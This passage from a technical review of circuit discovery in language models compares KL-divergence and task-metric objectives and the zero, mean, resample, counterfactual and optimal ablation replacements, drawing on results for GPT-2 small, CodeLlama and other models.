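Part of the reason is the trade-off in the example above, where the mask keeps a component only if dropping it would raise the divergence by more than it would lower the size penalty. Cancellation may also contribute. The output depends on the sum of what the heads write, so dropping a negative head together with a Name Mover of similar strength can shrink the circuit while leaving the probabilities almost unchanged. A matching objective therefore doesn't reward a circuit for outperforming the model, but it also doesn't guarantee that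 negative heads stay in.

### The case for matching, and a case against it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, generalise the point about negative heads. A model may perform worse on one task in exchange for better performance on other text. Some subnetwork may then have a lower task loss than the full model, and a search for the components with the lowest task loss will leave out mechanisms that affect the model's predictions on that task. Li and Janson call these mitigating mechanisms. A circuit trained to match the model's outputs can include them, and no subnetwork can score better than the model on this objective.

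Their other main argument is about information. A label is a single sample from the distribution of possible next tokens, whereas the model's output gives a probability for every token. Language models learn by minimising a loss that can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\ln p_M(y \mid x)\big] = c + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, p_M)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the true distribution of the next token and $c$ is a constant. Nobody can observe $\rho$. If the full model approximates it well, though, the divergence of a circuit from the model is close to its divergence from $\rho$. A researcher who only cared about task loss could then estimate it from fewer prompts by using the model's outputs.

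Li and Janson concede that GPT-2's predictions may approximate the true distribution poorly. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 below GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must be at least that far from the true distribution on average. They suggest that researchers could take the target from a larger model, but someone studying the largest model has no better one to use. The argument is also weaker for tasks like IOI than for ordinary text. In IOI, the researcher constructs each prompt so that one name is correct, so the model's probabilities add nothing to the label about which answer is right. The point about mitigating mechanisms is the better reason to match the model's outputs because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

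Li and Janson also describe a case in which matching is too strict a requirement. A model might compute a nearly optimal solution and then add noise that changes individual predictions but not the average task loss. The part that computes the solution satisfactorily explains how the model does the task, but it doesn't fully explain the model's predictions, so a matching objective would give it a worse score for leaving out the noise. The circuit needs to include the noise only if the goal is to predict the model's individual mistakes rather than to explain how it finds the answer.

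### From subnetwork probing to Edge Pruning

Conmy and colleagues first switched Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probing to a KL target to compare it fairly with ACDC. They made three changes to the method.

1. They removed the probe. BERT had needed a trained classification head to output parts of speech, but GPT-2 small already outputs the next token.
2. They replaced the loss on labels with the metric that ACDC was using, which in the main experiments was the KL divergence from the full model.
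3. They moved the mask from weights to activations. In the original method, lowering a switch shrank a part's output towards zero. In the new version, it blends the part's normal activation with its activation on an altered prompt.

The second change is to the target and the third is to the replacement, so comparing the old method with the new one wouldn't show the effect of either change alone. After trying several metrics, Conmy and colleagues called KL divergence "the least flawed" of them. It applies to any next-token prediction and doesn't require the researcher to choose a wrong answer for comparison. They found that it generally gave good results, except on the docstring task.

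Edge Pruning, which puts a switch on every connection, made the matching objective the definition of the problem. For a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $\tilde{x}$, Bhaskar and colleagues look for the circuit $C$ that solves

$$\arg\min_C \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c,$$

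where $|C|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full model, and $c$ is the required sparsity. During training, component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(z_{0i}\,y_0 + (1-z_{0i})\,\tilde{y}_0 + \sum_{1 \le j < i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big).$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the switch on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of component $j$ when the full model runs on the altered prompt.

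This formula changes how the transformer has to run. Normally, components read from a shared running total of earlier outputs. With a switch on every edge, each component reads its own mixture of those outputs, so the program has to store them all and combine them separately for each component. The extra memory is one reason Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 high-end GPUs for a model with 13 billion parameters.

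They enforce the sparsity constraint by adding

$$\lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$$

to the KL loss. In this expression $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is a target that rises steadily during training. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep up the pressure towards the target. In early attempts, switches on edges alone had difficulty reaching high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a switch for each component, which removes all of its outgoing edges at once.

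Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on IOI prompts from 30 templates, using 200 training examples and removing 96.6% of the edges. The resulting circuits had a KL divergence of 0.25 from GPT-2 small, which fell to 0.20 with 100,000 examples. ACDC's circuits had a divergence of 0.92, and those from edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each edge from gradients, had 3.47. Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence of a random choice between the two names at 0.69. The experiments show that gradient descent is good at minimising the matching loss, but they don't test whether it is the right loss to minimise.

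Researchers still used KL divergence from the full model in 2026, including in methods that don't train a new mask from scratch for each task. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) score the components of a small model and train a matrix that converts those scores into a mask over a larger model. Their training loss is the KL divergence plus a penalty on the average switch value. *IBCircuit* adds its information penalty to a KL loss. In *MechRL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent removes edges and receives a reward based on a normalised KL divergence.

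*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) accepts a circuit in the language model Qwen3-1.7B if its divergence is at most 20% of the divergence that results from ablating everything. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but a circuit can pass with a large divergence if ablating everything is very destructive.

### Matching a single number

A researcher can also match the model on a single number $F$ instead of the whole distribution, with the loss $|F(\text{circuit}) - F(\text{model})|$. In the work on Gemma 9B, $F$ was the logit difference.

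Conmy and colleagues tried matching the partly pruned model's logit difference to a reference value in ACDC and found this unstable. The search removed an edge whenever doing so widened the gap between the two by less than a threshold. In one run of an early version on IOI, the logit difference rose as high as 5.0 and fell as low as 1.5, compared with a reference value of 3.55.

Such swings make the final circuit depend on the order in which the search visits the components. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the logit difference. If the current value is 5.0, removing the component lowers it to 4.0, which is closer to 3.55, so the search discards the component. If the current value is 3.0, removing the component lowers it to 2.0, which is farther from 3.55, so the search keeps it. The search would make the opposite decisions for a component that subtracts 1.0.

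KL divergence reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because an overconfident circuit still moves closer to the model when it loses a helpful part. The divergence depends on the probability of every token, so a circuit has fewer ways to score well through errors that cancel. Training all the switches together avoids a fixed order of removal, but errors can still cancel when the loss uses a single number, such as the logit difference. Many combinations of positive and negative components produce the same logit difference, and if the loss compares averages, a value that is too high on one prompt can offset a value that is too low on another.

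### Accuracy and agreement

A circuit can have nearly the same accuracy as the full model and still give different answers. Bhaskar and colleagues reported both accuracy and agreement with the full model's answers for CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for programming, on evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit for prompts with only an instruction and another for prompts with three solved examples.

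| Prompt | Edges kept, out of 3,872,820 | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit gives the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Three solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

With only an instruction, the model's and the circuit's accuracies differ by less than three percentage points, but their answers differ on one prompt in ten. If nearly every answer is "True" or "False", then the model is right and the circuit wrong on about 6% of all prompts, and the reverse holds on about 4%. These differences mostly cancel out in the accuracy figures. Two systems that score 82% and 79.25% on a true-or-false task could agree on anywhere from 61% to 97% of the prompts.

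The circuit corrects about a fifth of the model's mistakes, even though Bhaskar and colleagues trained it to copy the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a much larger gap on IOI. They split the prompts into those GPT-2 small gets right and wrong, and measured how often several circuits chose the same name as the model. With average activations replacing the missing parts, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% (Edge Pruning) to 41.7% of its errors. With activations from altered prompts instead, Edge Pruning's circuits matched the model's average logit difference almost exactly (a normalised score of 1.002, where 1 is a perfect match) but reproduced only 17.6% of its errors.

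Errors are rare on IOI, so they contribute little to the average KL divergence. One of Zhang and colleagues' test sets had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. When they reran ACDC with half the total weight on errors, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't fully explain the lower agreement on errors, because the gap also appeared on a set of science questions that Gemma-2 got wrong 38.4% of the time. There, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors.

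In many errors, the model's top two candidates also have similar logits, so a small change can reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing correct and wrong answers with the same logit difference between the top two candidates. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank in several of the science-question settings but persisted for every IOI circuit they tested.

The circuits failed to reproduce some of the model's errors because they left out parts that contributed to those errors. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 pairs of a head and a token position to Wang and colleagues' hand-traced circuit. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell by only 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. In one case they traced, the correct name was Katie and the model chose Vanessa. The restored parts made a Name Mover Head copy "Katie"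 less and a Negative Name Mover Head suppress it more. This suppression contributed to the model's mistake, but a task objective rewards a mask for removing it.

A circuit with a low KL divergence from the full model can still give a different answer. If the model splits its probability 0.51 to 0.49 between two names and a circuit splits it 0.49 to 0.51, they choose different names although the divergence is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives the model's preferred name a probability of 0.95 chooses the same name as the model, but its divergence is 0.80. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods, including ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges, on IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence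 was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts or, for Greater-Than, at giving valid years.

Near-ties can explain some of these reversals, but Geng and colleagues also attribute reversals to the activations that replace the missing parts. They selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the model's normal signals, after which the ranking was correct in 96.

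## What replaces the masked-out parts

The choice of replacement can change which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues also compared pairs of circuits on InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain a known circuit. When activations from other prompts replaced the masked-out parts, KL divergence favoured the worse of two ACDC circuits in 8.4% of pairs. When zeros replaced them, the figure was 51.9%, although the circuits and their performance on new prompts hadn't changed. In the misranked pairs from edge-level subnetwork probing on the hand-studied tasks, the circuit that KL favoured under zero ablation performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other.

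### Five replacements

Let $y(x)$ be the normal output of a masked-out part on prompt $x$, and let $r$ be the value that the rest of the model receives instead.

| Ablation | Replacement | What $r$ still carries about $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ | Nothing, not even what all the prompts have in common |
| Mean | $r = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[y(x')]$ | Only what the prompts have in common |
| Resample | $r = y(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | What the prompts have in common, mixed with the details of an unrelated prompt |
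| Counterfactual | $r = y(\tilde{x})$, with $\tilde{x}$ the altered version of $x$ | Everything that $x$ shares with $\tilde{x}$ |
| Optimal | $r = a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\Vert\, p_a)\big]$ | Nothing specific to $x$, but training fits $a^*$ to the set of prompts |

In the last row, $p_a$ is the model's prediction when the part always outputs the constant $a$. Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of $x$ and partial if it can depend on $x$. Counterfactual ablation is the only partial ablation in the table.

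Papers don't use these names consistently. Many use "resample ablation" whenever the replacement activation comes from another prompt, even an altered version of the original. Wang and colleagues combined two of the rows when they evaluated the IOI circuit, averaging activations over prompts with the names changed.

A masked-out component's output can be set to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing makes zero a neutral value for the model. If a component's output is always near 5, setting it to 0 passes on an extreme signal. Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, could teach a model to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson consider this but note that retraining produces a different model from the one under study, and that dropout encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes circuits harder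 to isolate.

Averages can also reveal information about individual prompts. Li and Janson compute a separate average for each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. The average at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would identify it, so they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can make the model's predictions worse. In deletion, the model loses the information about the prompt that the replaced part carried. In spoofing, the replacement inserts wrong information. That information may lead the model to treat $x$ as if it were some other prompt, or it may contradict what the remaining parts carry, giving later components a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

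A small example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose two prompts are equally common, there are two possible answers, and the model relies entirely on one part to distinguish the prompts. It gives the first answer a probability of 0.99 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. Suppose we then replace that part and run the first prompt.

- If the replacement only deletes information, the model should hedge and give each answer 0.5. The KL divergence from the full model is $0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.64$.
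- If the replacement is the part's activation on the second prompt, the model gives the second prompt's answer. The divergence is $0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 4.50$.

Resample ablation would draw the right prompt half the time, with zero loss, and the wrong one the other half, so its average loss would be 2.25. No replacement that ignores the prompt can bring the average loss below 0.64 in this example. The remaining 1.61 comes from spoofing, so a researcher who took 2.25 as the importance of the part would overestimate it by more than a factor of three.

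The same thing happens in a real model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every activation in the model with its average, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations pointed to the other athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these replacements. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the researchers who found the circuit, whose aim was to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

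Resample ablation seems to work much worse on some datasets than on others because it introduces contradictory information. Li and Janson's Greater-Than prompts all follow one template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years. Their IOI prompts follow many templates, so two random prompts can differ at almost every position. Under resample ablation, an optimised circuit had a KL divergence of 0.056 on Greater-Than and 1.779 on IOI. Under counterfactual ablation, where the altered prompt keeps the template, the KL divergence was 0.021 on Greater-Than and 0.191 on IOI. IOI was harder to match under both methods, but the gap between the tasks was far wider under resample ablation.

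### The best constant

Li and Janson want to measure how well the model could do without a part, so they look for the replacement that does the least damage while carrying no information about the prompt. They give a short proof that no total ablation can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation.

1. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over all prompts when the part always outputs the constant $a$. By definition, $a^*$ is the value that makes $g(a)$ as small as possible.
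2. Zero and the mean are both constants. Their losses are $g(0)$ and $g(\mathbb{E}[y])$, and neither can be below $g(a^*)$.
3. Resample ablation uses a random value, but the draw doesn't depend on the prompt. For any particular draw $a$, the average loss over prompts is therefore $g(a)$, and the overall loss is the average of $g(a)$ over all draws.
4. Since no $g(a)$ is below $g(a^*)$, their average can't be either.

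Step 3 fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement changes with the prompt. A counterfactual replacement could therefore do better than any constant by containing useful information about $x$.

Li and Janson argue that any loss above $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing, because the constant achieves the lower loss without revealing anything more about the prompt. But $g(a^*)$ itself may still include some spoofing. In the two-prompt example, the constant reaches 0.64 only if some value makes the model hedge. If every value points firmly to one prompt or the other, the best constant does no better than resampling.

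In general, $a^*$ has no formula. If the loss were squared error and the rest of the model responded linearly to the part, the best constant would be the mean. Transformers aren't linear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They tried this on GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, using IOI prompts and the KL divergence from the full model as the loss.

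| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value, not from losing the component's information. Optimal ablation also ranks components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson count this in its favour because they consider a well-chosen counterfactual the best earlier method for isolating the effect of deletion.

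The two methods give almost equal losses on the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under the other method. A few components must therefore look far more important when their activations come from an altered prompt, and those are probably the ones that matter most in a circuit search.

To find circuits, Li and Janson train the constants together with the mask. Each component has a single constant, which any later component receives in place of its output when the connection between them is switched off. Gradients update the constant only when a connection is fully off, because the best value to blend with the normal activation isn't necessarily the best value to replace it with. ACDC can't use optimal ablation this way, because each candidate circuit would need its own trained constants.

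On IOI, the best 1,000-edge circuit had a KL divergence 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Li and Janson used the same constant at every token position for optimal ablation, while the averages in mean ablation could vary by position. The proof doesn't guarantee that optimal ablation does better under that restriction, so its margin over mean ablation is informative. Still, a method that chooses its replacements to reduce the loss should reach a low loss, and this alone doesn't make the circuit a better description of the model.

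Li and Janson also draw evidence from hand-traced circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-traced circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-traced ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. If the people who studied these tasks closely found roughly the right parts, a good measure should not rate their circuits as poorly as the other ablations do. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-traced circuits are close to complete, and the parts that Zhang and colleagues restored suggest that the IOI circuit isn't.

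### How the replacement changes the question

When replacements preserve what the prompts have in common, a circuit doesn't need the parts that compute those shared features. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from compiling a program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head receives an edge directly from the input and uses it only to get each token's position.

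Suppose an edge carries positional information to an attention head. This information is the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activations with those from another input (resample ablation) preserves it, and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) removes the information, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Whether to include it depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

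Conmy and colleagues judged their search methods against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from other inputs. They did not notice the mismatch. Miller and colleagues judged the methods against the circuit that is correct under resample ablation and had all of them remove edges instead of whole components. ACDC, subnetwork probing and a third method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

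Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt calls for a name, so replacing masked-out activations in GPT-2 small with averages, or with activations from an altered prompt, preserves the information that a name comes next. The circuit then only has to include what determines which name the model chooses. If zeros replace the activations instead, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

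A circuit's size therefore means little unless we know what replaced the masked-out parts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way of training models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, uses activations from altered prompts as the replacement when finding circuits. When average activations were used instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The first two circuits had evidently depended on context that the altered prompts supplied. The paper notes that its edge counts don't imply the circuits would work with everything else set to zero. A stricter replacement can still give smaller circuits, as Drori found using zeros in weight-sparse models.

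*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit's accuracy under resample ablation as an upper limit on what the circuit could do alone. This makes sense if the replacement activations help by supplying the shared context. But they can also do harm, so the score is not always an upper limit. The sports circuit, for example, scored lower with another athlete's activations than with averages.

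### How sensitive the scores are

Miller and colleagues also measured how much a fixed circuit's score depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues had defined their IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they measured its score, 87% of the model's logit difference, by replacing whole heads outside the circuit. This left every edge between two heads in the circuit intact, even if they had not listed it.

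When Miller and colleagues removed every unlisted edge, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from individual altered prompts instead of averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads. Scores fell again when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the specified ones.

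Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, and the circuit's score rises steadily as more prompts are used. A plausible reason is that an average over a few prompts still partly reflects the particular names in them, which is a mild form of spoofing.

The averaging method also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios, 200% and 80%, is 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for individual prompts varied widely under either method, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

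The docstring circuit was also sensitive to the choice of replacement. When Miller and colleagues removed edges, the circuit did much better with average activations than with activations from other prompts. They suggest that its discoverers might have trusted it much less if they had tested it with activations from other prompts, or more if they had used averages.

Some ablation choices follow from how the circuit is specified. If it is specified by edges and token positions, the ablation should be too. Whether to replace the masked-out parts with zeros, averages or activations from altered prompts depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

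### Choosing the altered prompt

In counterfactual ablation, the choice of altered input determines what the circuit has to explain. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that this input "defines the task to a large extent". On IOI, if a random name replaces one of the names, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the correct name to a random one, which is different from explaining how the model produces the correct name. *MIB* therefore fixes the altered version of every prompt, so that it compares all methods on the same task.

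An altered prompt can be neutral or can have a different answer. The 1701 prompt for Greater-Than is neutral because almost any two-digit ending is valid. The IOI version with three unrelated names is neutral between the two original names. But the altered prompts for the sports circuit each had a different sport as the answer. Replacements from such prompts push the model toward that other answer, so a low score may mean only that this push was stronger than the circuit's signal. A neutral prompt reduces this effect, but some tasks have no obvious neutral version.

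Someone has to devise the altered prompts for each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses a different small edit for each of its four tasks. Every edit has to keep the number of tokens the same, because the methods swap activations position by position. Li and Janson give simple cases where this is hard. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the activation for "city" would replace the one for "in". Swapping two sentences in a set of directions changes nearly every position, and a misspelling often does too, because the model may split the misspelled word into different tokens. For broad abilities such as keeping text grammatical, no one can write a matching altered prompt for each natural sentence.

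A more serious objection is that counterfactual replacements leak information. Because $y(\tilde{x})$ depends on $x$, it may contain information that helps the circuit do the task, such as the shared variable name in Gao and colleagues' variable-type task. They say average activations lead to "much more *complete*" circuits than activation patching. They also acknowledge the usual complaints about averages, including that an average can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own and can remove variation the model depends on.

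How far the details of the altered prompt matter probably depends on whether they change the question. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, compared several alterations that were all meant to remove the same feature. They studied ESM-3, a protein language model that predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of the sequence. If a stretch of amino acids occurs twice, the model can copy the hidden one from the other occurrence. To find the circuit for this, they altered the other occurrence in four ways:

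- replacing every amino acid with the substitute most similar to it, according to a standard matrix based on evolutionary patterns
- replacing half of them with the least similar substitutes
- shuffling their order
- hiding all of them.

They scored components with a gradient method and kept enough of the highest-scoring ones for the circuit to retain 85% of the model's performance. They did not train a mask, but the replacement has the same role as it would with a trained mask.

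When the two occurrences differed slightly, as they often do in natural proteins, the most similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits, which were largely contained in the circuits from the other alterations. One would expect this if a similar substitute preserves the chemical character of the sequence, leaving less for the circuit to explain. When the occurrences were identical, replacing half the amino acids with dissimilar ones gave circuits of about the same size.

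Circuits found with one alteration also worked about as well when Pomerants and colleagues tested them with another. Shuffling recovered 83.29% of the individual neurons they had identified with similar substitutes, and 73.5% of those that respond to biological categories. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of alteration affects how compact the circuit is more than the underlying mechanism. But all four alterations were designed to break the repetition, so the agreement is weak evidence about cases like the variable name, where the replacement hides part of the mechanism.

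Comparisons between ablations can also favour the one used in the evaluation. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with three replacements, then tested all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which takes its replacement values from altered prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 for those found with averages and 0.30 for those found with optimal constants. They expected counterfactual ablation to do best because the search and the test then use the same replacement.

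A small model with a known IOI circuit allows a check that doesn't depend on a replacement. Mueller and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the circuit's true edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and altered prompts 0.73, so the large advantage had disappeared. Such small differences in one model are only weak evidence, particularly since the best score, 0.81, came from a more elaborate gradient method that used altered prompts. Mueller and colleagues also trained their constants on the correct answers before the search began, because training them together with the mask took too much computation, so the test doesn't show how well Li and Janson's full method would do.

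### Can trained constants create a circuit?

Optimal ablation avoids the need for paired prompts, but it adds trained constants to the model. For GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs, these amount to about 18,000 numbers, which gradient descent adjusts for the same objective as the mask. Besides standing in for missing information, a constant might push a later component into a state that helps with the task, much as fine-tuning would. Cao and colleagues showed with reset models that training a mask can build part of a solution, and trained constants provide more parameters for doing so.

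Li and Janson reply that constants can't perform any new computation, because each one is the same for every prompt, so anything that varies between prompts must pass through the remaining edges. To test this, they trained constants for random circuits of roughly 400 to 500 edges on IOI and 200 to 300 on Greater-Than.

| KL divergence from the full model | IOI, random circuits | IOI, optimised circuit | Greater-Than, random circuits | Greater-Than, optimised circuit |
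|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Optimal ablation | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

Trained constants helped the random circuits, especially on IOI, but left them far from matching the model. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches here instead of the usual 10,000, but a smaller check suggested that more training would have helped the random circuits very little.

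This rules out the possibility that constants can make almost any set of edges do the task. But the search trains the mask and the constants together, so, unlike random selection, it can find the particular edges for which a well-chosen constant makes the most difference. A stronger control would run the whole search on a model with reset weights, as Cao and colleagues did, and measure how low the loss goes.

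Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't use for the task, especially if several paths through the model lead to the same answer. They argue that this is unlikely for a sufficiently complex task because a model has limited capacity, and keeping many dormant mechanisms that could do the same job would waste it.

This argument has some force against large, complicated duplicates with no other purpose, but less against mechanisms that already exist for another purpose. For example, keeping a head that already copies names in one kind of sentence requires nothing extra, and a constant that makes later components respond to that head on IOI prompts would be enough to bring it into the circuit. Li and Janson themselves expect models trained with dropout to duplicate computation across components, which also weakens the argument.

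IOI, the task they tested the method on most fully, is a counterexample, because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the Name Movers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) cites evidence that ablating a whole layer can likewise cause later layers to compensate, an effect known as self-repair.

Some of this apparent repair may not require a dormant mechanism to switch on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) conjectures that a model often contains components that oppose a signal in its ordinary run. When a constant replaces the signal, these components have less to oppose, and their output shifts in a way that looks like compensation. GPT-2 small's negative heads, which do less harm once the Name Movers stop copying, fit this description. According to the paper, the conjecture would be refuted by a component that has almost no connection to the signal in the intact model but becomes active when the signal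 is ablated. The backup heads, as Wang and colleagues describe them, seem closer to this case.

A mask can rely on backups under any of the five replacements, not just optimal ablation, and backups were first found with average activations. Optimal ablation adds to the risk because its constants can take values that make the backups work better than they would with a zero or an average.

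## Experiments that change only the objective or only the replacement

When Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to circuits in 2023, they changed the target and the replacement together. In the appendices of the same paper, they separated the two changes by training the mask with every combination of two targets and two replacements. Their results are several years old and mostly concern GPT-2 small, but they are still unusually direct evidence about the effect of each change.

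### Four versions of one mask

Conmy and colleagues used three tasks (docstrings, Greater-Than and IOI) whose circuits other researchers had already traced by hand. They treated each circuit as the right answer and measured how well a trained mask recovered its edges.

Each value of the size penalty $\lambda$ gives a different circuit. For each circuit, they calculated the true positive rate (the share of the reference edges it included) and the false positive rate (the share of all other edges it included). They plotted the first rate against the second for many values of $\lambda$ and used the area under the curve as the score. A method that finds every reference edge before any other edge scores 1.

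A method that ranks edges at random scores about 0.5 if it produces circuits of many different sizes. With few circuits, the score can be lower, because Conmy and colleagues assumed that the true positive rate doesn't improve between one measured circuit and the next. If the only circuit between the empty one and the full model contained half the reference edges and half the other edges, the score would be 0.25. A score well below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the mask systematically avoided the right edges.

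| Replacement | Target | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | KL divergence | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Altered prompt | Task metric | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.428 | 0.163 | 0.486 |
| Zero | Task metric | 0.482 | 0.639 | 0.393 |

The replacement affected the score more than the target did. Using zeros instead of values from altered prompts lowered the score in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.41. Switching the target raised the score in some comparisons and lowered it in others, with an average change of 0.125 in size.

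When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, the choice of objective made almost no difference on docstrings or Greater-Than, but KL divergence was clearly better on IOI. When the replacements were zeros, the objective mattered most on Greater-Than, where the task metric scored 0.639 and KL divergence scored 0.163. The objective can therefore matter a great deal, but in this experiment it did so mainly when the replacement was already working badly.

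Training maximised the task metric, which was the logit difference for docstrings and IOI and the probability difference for Greater-Than. The experiment therefore didn't test cross-entropy on the correct answer. Cross-entropy gives less credit for overconfidence, so it might have done better on IOI.

The masks also switched components on or off, rather than individual edges. Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two surviving components as part of the circuit, so the edge scores only roughly measure what the mask learned. When they scored components instead, the advantage of KL divergence on IOI with altered prompts shrank from 0.116 to 0.045 (0.842 against 0.797). Replacing activations with zeros still did much worse than replacing them with activations from altered prompts on all three tasks.

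The result doesn't hold for every search method. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, was much more sensitive to the target. With altered prompts, replacing KL divergence with the task metric lowered its score from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than and from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI. Keeping KL divergence but switching from altered prompts to zeros lowered the scores to 0.701 on Greater-Than and 0.539 on IOI. The target therefore mattered more than the replacement on Greater-Than, and the two mattered about equally on IOI.

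### What the reference circuits reward

A high score shows only that the mask agrees with a circuit that researchers had already proposed using similar methods. Miller and colleagues list the ablation used to find each hand-traced circuit. Wang and colleagues used averages for IOI, while the docstring and Greater-Than studies swapped activations between prompts. None of the three used zeros. A search that uses altered prompts therefore has an advantage, because it applies nearly the same test that produced the reference circuits.

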